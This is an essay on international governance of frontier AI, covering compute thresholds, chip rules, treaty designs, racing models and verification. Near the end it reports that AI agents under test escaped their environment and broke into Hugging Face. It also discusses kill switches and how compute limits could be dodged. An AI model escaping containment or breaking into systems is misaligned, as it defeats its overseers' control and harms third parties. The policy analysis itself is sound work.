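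The three cases differ mainly in what holds an attacker back. A nuclear bomb needs a certain mass of material, and better design cannot reduce that mass a hundredfold. Making a virus takes skill and information but very little material. In AI, knowledge can replace computation. A better method lets a developer reach the same result with fewer chips, so any limit on chips needs regular revision.

### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

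Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a complete treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site.

The ban would cover models that were already in use when Scher and colleagues wrote, such as V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3×10^24 FLOP. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they limit training computation instead and set the limit low to leave a safety margin.

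The limit on chips is there to make the limit on training enforceable. The time a training run takes is

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so a reasonable estimate is about 400 trillion (4×10^14) useful operations per second. At that rate, sixteen chips perform 6.4×10^15 operations per second and need about 1.6×10^8 seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP, while a thousand chips need about a month.

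| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | How hard the cluster is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Very hard |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Hard |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |

The last column, which broadly follows the estimates of Scher and colleagues, shows where the scheme is weakest. A cluster of a thousand chips could break the ban within a month, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence agencies would find it. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, the cluster would cost about $31 million, which many companies and nearly every government could afford. Somebody might also spread the same chips over 63 sites, with at most 16 at each. Under the treaty, they would count as one cluster if they worked on the same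 task, but inspectors would first have to discover that they did.

The five-year figure is also sensitive to assumptions about how the chips are used. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator would use an 8-bit number format, which roughly doubles the chip's speed, and would keep it busy half the time. On those assumptions, 16 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. A small group seems unlikely to succeed at five years of secret training, but two years seems more plausible.

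Existing models need a separate limit. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The draft treaty would let people keep these models but ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. By the same arithmetic, 16 unmonitored chips would reach that limit in about six months, or 73 days on the faster assumptions. The chip limit is therefore much less effective at stopping someone from improving an existing model than from training a new one.

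### The American rule on rented chips

The United States now has a threshold of this kind, although its purpose is to hold back rival states. US export controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another listed country. The list also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

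The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit equals about 758 H100s, or 47 times what the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. A company renting just under that amount could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days, but would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore makes very large training runs difficult but hardly affects the smaller ones that worry Scher and colleagues.

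Its most useful feature for a designer is that it still applies after the chip is sold. If a data center that bought chips for one purpose later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, it then needs a license. Data centers already providing such services have 90 days to obtain one. Suppliers have to ask about a data center's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also covers renting chips to train models that then go to companies in the listed countries (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). It exempts one harmless use, the systems that recommend products and videos.

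It might fail in at least two ways. It adds up capacity across data centers only where they share resources or workloads, so a customer might stay under the limit by renting from several unconnected operators. Its legal basis is also uncertain. The agency behind it had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed one.

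### How thresholds erode

A threshold in FLOP limits the computation used to train a model, but the danger depends on the model's capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the relation between the two changes, using a single scale of capability that combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests. Within families of Meta models trained by the same method at different sizes, capability rose by about 0.168 points each time computation grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Better methods added about 0.297 points a year at the frontier without any extra computation. The computation needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

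At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^24 in about 2.6 years (log(100)/log(6)). A run that now occupies a thousand chips for a month would need only 16 chips for a month after about 2.3 years. To hold the permitted capability constant, the treaty's technical body would have to cut the 10^24 limit sixfold every year. After 2.6 years the ban would begin at 10^22 FLOP, which 16 unmonitored chips can reach in 18 days.

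The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It comes from three families of models, whose estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold, at which the same erosion would take 4.2 years instead of 2.6. At fiftyfold, it would take 14 months. A threshold that is safe at the low end of this range is useless at the high end, so a designer can't wait for a better estimate.

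Recent models suggest that the erosion is real. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many of them far less. A 2023 US government order, revoked in 2025, had required developers to report training runs above that level. Had the order survived, it would have missed most of these models only three years after it was written.

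One alternative is to limit a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this in November 2026. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computation, so a limit on it doesn't erode in the same way. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the previous years. More chips may account for some of this acceleration, so it doesn't directly measure erosion, but it makes forecasts based on data up to 2025 look optimistic.

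Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code or solve scientific problems. In his figures, reported by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan would add tests of capability, outside auditors and a delay before a laboratory uses a new model to build the next one. These additions are sensible, but capability can be tested only once the model exists. Computation is still the one quantity that an inspector can limit before training starts, so the threshold is worth keeping, though not as the only control.

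### Why knowledge has to be controlled too

Because research erodes limits on chips, a durable limit requires restricting research too. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they fear that without them ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Their treaty would restrict research on more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

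The chip limit would not stop much of the research, which needs very few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computation behind each from the original publication. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and the draft treaty would leave twice that many chips unmonitored.

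The transformer, the design on which today's language models are based, is the most striking example of an advance that data center inspectors would have had no reason to notice. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced it took about 4×10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could now perform in a little over a day. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold.

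Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and the later training stages, so the research took more computation than they show. But researchers under a cap would use their chips more carefully. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year, and if the trend in hardware continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need around a thousand H100s. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are worth using. A chip limit would probably slow researchers in confirming new ideas more than in discovering them. That would help somewhat, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of under eight H100s in the world.

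Knowledge fails most of the five tests. It is necessary, but anyone can copy it with almost no effort, it leaves little trace, and a hospital and a weapons program may use the same mathematics. The United States has tried to control it before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. The government also treated encryption as a munition until 1996, by which time strong encryption software had spread around the world.

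Secrecy can also reveal what it is meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. If a treaty listed forbidden topics in AI, people running a covert project would learn from it where to look, and a vague list would scare people away from harmless work.

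Controlling the people who have the knowledge is more promising, at least at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that far fewer are critical to the best models. Governments could keep in touch with a group this small and pay its members to do other work, as they did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Scher guesses that outlawing the research would cut effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, erosion that now takes 2.6 years would take at least 26. But the guess is speculative, and the few who carried on might be the most able or best funded.

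AI systems that do research would undo much of this advantage, because a government can interview 5,000 people but cannot count the copies of a program. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. Knowledge also leaks between companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from the Americans. They learn from published techniques, stolen secrets and distillation (training one model on the output of another). Controls on chips alone would leave most of these channels open.

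### Signs that a chokepoint has failed

The clearest sign that a control is failing is that somebody achieves the dangerous result with less of the controlled input. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would test models trained in the monitored band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If a model trained with 10^22 FLOP could do what had required 10^24 when the treaty was signed, the ban would no longer stop developers from training models with the capabilities it was meant to prevent. In biology, the equivalent would be a laboratory that makes a dangerous virus without placing any order that a supplier could have refused.

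Accounts that don't balance are another sign, and even small gaps matter. If factories shipped ten million AI chips a year and one in ten thousand went missing, a cluster built from the missing thousand could break the 10^24 limit in a month. Smuggling that doesn't show up in the accounts may show up in prices. Under an effective embargo, buyers have to pay smugglers much more than the market price. If that difference shrinks, it suggests that smuggling has become easy or that the buyers have found another supplier, which is just as bad.

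If suppliers start refusing fewer DNA orders, the controls may be deterring people, or customers may have bought their own synthesizers. Synthesizer sales would help to show which. The parties should agree in advance which measurements would trigger a tighter limit, because a government that benefits from the old limit will dispute the evidence once it arrives. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

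## Bringing states into an agreement and keeping them in it

A limit on chips or training binds only the states that accept it. Each state gives up a chance at a large prize for a lower risk of catastrophe, and some governments would find this trade much more attractive than others. A simple model of the choice helps explain which states would refuse and what might change their minds.

### When a halt is worth more than a race

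Suppose a state can either race to build a powerful technology or join a halt that every other state observes. Let w be its chance of winning the race, V the value of winning, r the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, L the loss if it does, and B the value of the halt. The state prefers the halt when

B > w·V − r·L

In one example, B = 0, the chance of winning is even (w = 0.5), V = 100 and L = 1,000. A government that believes r is 10 percent expects 50 − 100 = −50 from racing, so it halts. One that believes r is 2 percent expects 50 − 20 = 30, so it races. Both reason soundly but disagree about a fact, the value of r. Racing and halting have equal expected value when r is 5 percent. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, which is high enough to justify a halt in this example. A government that thinks extinction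 is more than ten times as bad as victory is good would halt at a lower r.

The dividing line also depends on who is ahead.

| Chance of winning (w) | Value of racing if r is 6% | The state prefers a halt if it believes r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −50 | 1% |
| 20% | −40 | 2% |
| 50% | −10 | 5% |
| 80% | +20 | 8% |
| 90% | +30 | 9% |

If two rivals agree that r is 6 percent and one has an 80 percent chance of winning, the leader will refuse to halt, even though a halt would leave the two better off in total. Both would gain if the follower offered the leader something worth between 20 and 40, such as tariff cuts or a share of later benefits. Without such an offer, the leader will tend to see a proposed halt as a trick. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, Donald Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, according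 to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. By the same arithmetic, a follower's enthusiasm for a halt is weak evidence that it fears the technology, since a state with a 20 percent chance of winning should want a halt at any r above 2 percent.

Some American policymakers want a longer lead before they negotiate. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) puts the American lead at six to twelve months and describes a plan to extend it to as much as two years, so that China would settle quickly for fear of a worse deal later. In the table, moving the leader from 80 to 90 percent makes the follower keener to settle but also makes racing more attractive to the leader. The plan therefore works only if American leaders are still willing to stop once they are further ahead.

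Mahmood adds that past strategic arms agreements came either at parity or after one side concluded that it could not win. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is at least a partial counterexample. The United States could have outbuilt everyone but accepted parity with Britain, while Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of them. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934 and left two years later, so unequal agreements may be harder to maintain than to reach.

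The inequality compares a race with a halt by everyone, and halting alone is a much worse option. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A government that believes r is 10 percent may therefore keep racing until it is confident the others will stop too.

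The risk r also varies, depending on how hard the parties race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI turns out safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between them.

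Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that one leads by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. This is worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)·s, the follower's expected payoff from letting the leader win, where e measures how bad each team considers a rival's victory. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If both teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1), a lead of 0.2 allows at most a 20 percent chance of a safe outcome. At e = 0.4 the same lead allows 50 percent, and at e = 0.2 it allows complete safety.

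This is the best argument for a longer American lead, provided that the leader uses the lead for safety. Reducing enmity would work just as well. Extra teams can also increase the danger. More surprisingly, information can too, because a team that knows exactly how far it trails also knows how much safety it has to give up to win. Openness about capabilities may therefore do harm while states are still free to race, and become useful only once there is a limit to check.

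### When a member cheats

Once a halt is in place, a member may consider breaking it in secret. Let G be the gain if nobody notices, P the penalty if somebody does, and d the chance of detection. Cheating is worth (1 − d)·G − d·P, so the member complies only if

d > G / (G + P)

If a state gains 80 by cheating and the penalty is 40, the chance of detection must exceed two in three to deter it. That threshold falls to one in three if the penalty is 160, and to one in ten if it is 720. These figures assume that detection comes early enough to cancel the gain. If the cheater keeps what it has built and only incurs the penalty, a penalty of 40 does not deter it even when detection is certain.

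A skeptical government that cheats after everyone else has stopped expects to win easily. With the earlier numbers, its expected gain is 80, which is the prize of 100 minus 20 for a 2 percent risk of losing 1,000. A government that puts the risk at 10 percent would expect to gain nothing by cheating, even if nobody ever found out. The threat of penalties is therefore needed mainly for members that doubt the danger. A member that feared the danger when it signed may become one of them, because a skeptical government may win its next election.

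A two-in-three chance of detection is a much lower requirement than the 99.99 percent that might be needed against a million potential attackers. Governments have territory, trade and officials to lose, so the threat of punishment deters them far more than it deters Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

A member can also leave openly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows any party to withdraw on three months' notice, and most arms control treaties have a similar clause. A thousand chips would need about a month to exceed the draft AI treaty's training limit, so a comparable clause would give the other members roughly four months' warning. States probably would not sign a treaty they could never leave. It is more practical to reward members every year, so that B stays above the value of leaving, than to give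 all the rewards at signing.

### Five designs for an agreement

Proposals for AI differ mainly in who makes the decisions and in what a reluctant state gets for joining.

| Design | Who decides | Precedent | What attracts a reluctant state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council led by the United States and China | The two powers, at least at first | Cold War arms control | Security, access to AI, fear of sanctions | Both powers have to want it |
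| Inspection agency | Member states, through a board | IAEA | Assurance about its rivals | Somebody else has to make the rules it checks |
| Joint laboratory | The governments that own it | CERN, the European physics laboratory | A share of the results | The leader gives up its lead at once |
| Framework convention | All parties, at regular conferences | The ozone and climate conventions | Joining costs almost nothing | Binding limits may come late or never |
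| Standards body | Members, by published criteria | Financial Action Task Force | Trade with other compliant states | Little hold over the countries that make the AI |

Scher and colleagues choose the council because they think the agreement should reflect where power already lies. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive, and other states with leverage over AI could join later. Keeping the executive small makes the rules easier to change, which matters if the training limit has to be lowered every year. The two powers would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and would use sanctions if those offers failed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and propose building up to the full treaty in stages.

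Other states might not trust a promise of access, and a state that has given up its own AI program would want a stronger guarantee. In June 2026, for example, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

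National leaders mention an inspection agency more often than any other design. The IAEA began work in 1957, thirteen years before the NPT gave it the general task of checking that members were not building bombs. An AI agency could likewise start with voluntary inspections and shared technical standards while governments argued about limits. It could not enforce those limits by itself. If it reported violations to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA does, any of the five permanent members could veto a response, and two of the five are the leading AI powers.

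*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) goes further and proposes that governments do the dangerous research together. The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only project allowed to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human performance. Everyone else would work under a global cap on training. Researchers from all member states would study how to control advanced AI in closed facilities on an isolated network. The consortium would also maintain a "kill switch" for halting development or withdrawing a model in an emergency, and regulators would rehearse using it and time each shutdown.

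A joint laboratory can attract governments that a plain halt cannot, because it offers them part of the prize. A skeptic that believes the risk of a race is 2 percent and has an even chance of winning values the race at 30 and a halt at zero. If it expects half the prize from a joint laboratory that carries half the risk, it values the laboratory at 40 (50 for the prize minus 10 for the risk), so it joins. A skeptic with an 80 percent chance of winning values the race at 60 and stays out. MAGIC's staff would also learn the most dangerous methods in the world and could take them home if their government withdrew. Miotti compares MAGIC with CERN, but CERN avoids this problem because it publishes its results and does no military work.

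A framework convention starts with general aims, scientific reporting and a schedule of meetings, and leaves binding limits to later protocols. The first protocol on the ozone layer came two years after the framework convention. The UN climate convention dates from 1992, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defense.

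The newest and least demanding proposal is for an international standards body. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance program at Oxford, suggests it in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek translation of an essay from *Foreign Affairs*. He sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now. The Bulgarian news site Actualno gives the details of the proposal in *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*. Members would ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, require outside safety assessments and supervise AI that improves itself. The body would certify that a state had put the standards into law and enforced them, but no international inspectors would enter companies. Members would be encouraged to trade AI technology only with certified states.

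Trager's model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created by declaration in 1989 to fight money laundering. It puts negligent countries on gray and black lists, and banks then avoid them. About 200 jurisdictions now apply its standards. A similar body for AI could start within months and prepare the way for stricter rules. But wide adoption does not show that the standards work, since the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1 percent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. Such a low rate may be tolerable for money laundering, where each failure does limited harm, but not for a technology that could kill billions in one failure. A threat to cut off trade in AI would also work less well on the United States and China, the main exporters, than on countries that import it.

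### What earlier treaties achieved

Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from the uranium mines onward, rather than only inspecting it. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan for the United States, insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Within days, the Soviet Union proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs first and set up controls later. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union was set to veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

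Mistrust and the beginning of the Cold War might have defeated any plan, but the dispute over the order of concessions fits the model well. The American offer would have opened the closed Soviet Union to inspectors while the United States still had a monopoly on atomic weapons. A halt on those terms would have left Stalin worse off than no agreement, since his scientists, with help from spies, had a good chance of ending the monopoly anyway. The Soviet offer would have required the United States to disarm on trust, with almost no chance of detecting a violation. A treaty designer facing the same problem could divide both concessions into small steps and exchange them one at a time, so that neither side has to make its whole concession first.

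The NPT, which took effect in 1970, set unequal terms and compensated the states that gave up more. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep theirs, and they promised to negotiate about disarmament. All other members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, and about 190 states have joined the treaty. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, while North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. American protection of allies such as Germany and Japan also helped limit the number of nuclear powers, since it reduced their need for a bomb of their own.

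The conventions on biological and chemical weapons show how much can depend on design. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret program after joining. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, until the United States rejected it in 2001. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate and restricts trade in certain chemicals with states that stay out. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, so the convention's record is much better for declared weapons than for hidden ones.

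The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the most successful of these agreements, bound states to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they have eliminated about 99 percent of them. Every UN member has joined. Poor countries received ten extra years and money from a fund that has paid out more than $4 billion, while countries outside the protocol faced a ban on trade in the chemicals. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification. An AI treaty would need a similar procedure so that governments could lower a training limit as methods improve.

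This success is limited evidence about AI agreements, because states gave up things that were worth fairly little to them (in the model, V was small). Manufacturers found substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and by the 1990s most major powers saw little military use for nerve gas. The leading governments, by contrast, expect AI to bring them enormous wealth and military power. Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent in that respect, and the states that already had them kept them.

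### What statistical studies add

The cases don't show whether treaties change what states do or whether states mostly sign treaties that already suit them. If only countries with no interest in nuclear weapons had joined the NPT, its members would have an excellent record of compliance even though the treaty hadn't changed their behavior.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tested whether joining the NPT makes states less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They estimated each country's general willingness to join treaties from its record with other treaties, and adjusted for it when comparing NPT members with nonmembers. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple count, but only about a dozen states have pursued a bomb since 1970, so the classification of a few doubtful cases can change the estimate. The method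 also cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from the effects of things that came with it, such as American pressure or a private promise of protection.

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman and colleagues collected 224 studies of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not. Of the design choices negotiators can control, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to improve the results.

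The average should not discourage treaty designers too much, because researchers have studied only a small, unrepresentative sample of the more than 250,000 treaties that states have made. Comparing members with nonmembers can also miss a treaty's effect if the treaty changes how both groups behave, and the comparison is impossible if every country joined at about the same time. But the finding on enforcement is consistent with the cheating model, in which a promise without detection or a penalty deters nobody. The success of trade and finance treaties gives some support to Trager's idea of using market access as the reward, although trading partners usually gain immediately, while an AI treaty would require its members to give something up first.

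### Where AI diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China talk regularly about AI but have agreed on no limits to its development. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi came to Washington in September, the two governments established it as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits (Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*).

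The November meeting in Shenzhen added two understandings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding Bessent described. Without a written text, neither side has anything definite to check. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

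The United States and China remained rivals during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced its rule on rented chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi nevertheless called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China also formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, Asia Times (2026) reports.

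Smaller powers have asked for more than either leader has offered. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union asked companies for mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the call with Finland's president, compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

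The call is not binding and leaves its thresholds undefined. It does not ask outright for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The signatories have some leverage over the supply of chips because they include Germany and the Netherlands, where ASML is based. The day after the launch, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected international regulation of AI, as Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports.

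The UN's main contribution so far is scientific. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief on the loss of human control in September, and Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both the brief and the leaders' call, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). A panel like this can't impose limits, but it could bring governments' estimates of r closer together, and in the model those estimates determine whether governments want a halt. The panel will have more influence if American and Chinese officials accept its findings than if they appoint their own experts to dispute them.

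Pressure also comes from inside the companies. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law rather than a treaty. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. It might also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

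A wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than the American lead, even on the low estimate of six months, so the United States could impose it alone without falling behind. But if the wait applied to each new model, two or three delays could use up a six-month lead. American companies would then have good reason to want China bound by the same rule.

The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In late September, American companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and external audits, though Mahmood notes that it does not legally compel them to act. On December 3, officials and six of the companies set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of December and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. At the Asia-Pacific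 summit in Shenzhen, Trump said AI had "some bad elements" that needed watching, but he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". In the model, a government that expects to win and thinks the danger is small would take this position.

More than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). That deadline is less than a month away, and governments are not close to an agreement. The UN General Assembly will discuss responsible AI on December 15 to build support for a global dialogue in May 2027, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

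A modest goal for Miami would be to agree on what counts as an AI incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares the new channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, when both sides already knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The United States and China have no shared definition of an AI incident, so neither knows what it has to report. They could start with a case from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If American and Chinese officials agreed on whether such an event requires a call, and how soon, they would have the first rule in this field that each could see the other keep or break.

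## Checking that states comply

It is harder for a government to check whether a rival is keeping a limit on AI training than whether it reports AI incidents, because a state can respect the limit in its known data centers and break it in a secret one. Verification means the methods one party uses to gain justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. For nuclear and chemical weapons, it usually has four steps: states declare their sites and stocks, and inspectors confirm the declarations, monitor permitted activities, and search for anything undeclared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the problem for AI into declared and undeclared uses of chips.

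| Step | Nuclear or chemical practice | AI counterpart | State of the tools in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | Lists of plants, materials and weapons | Register of chips with their serial numbers | Ready |
| Confirm | Counting, weighing, sampling, seals | Random checks of chips against the register | Ready |
| Watch | Cameras, sensors, resident inspectors | Resident inspectors, limits on data links, power meters, tamper-resistant mechanisms in chips | Inspectors and cameras ready, most devices still research |
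| Search | Satellites, particle samples, intelligence, challenge inspections | Satellites, electricity records, chip sales, whistleblowers | Works for large sites, unreliable for small ones |

Progress on verification tools has been slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judged that inspectors could start visiting data centers immediately, but that the vast majority of the methods it surveyed needed years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspection as deployable now, but reports that the most demanding level of audit, with destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

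### Declaring stocks and confirming the declarations

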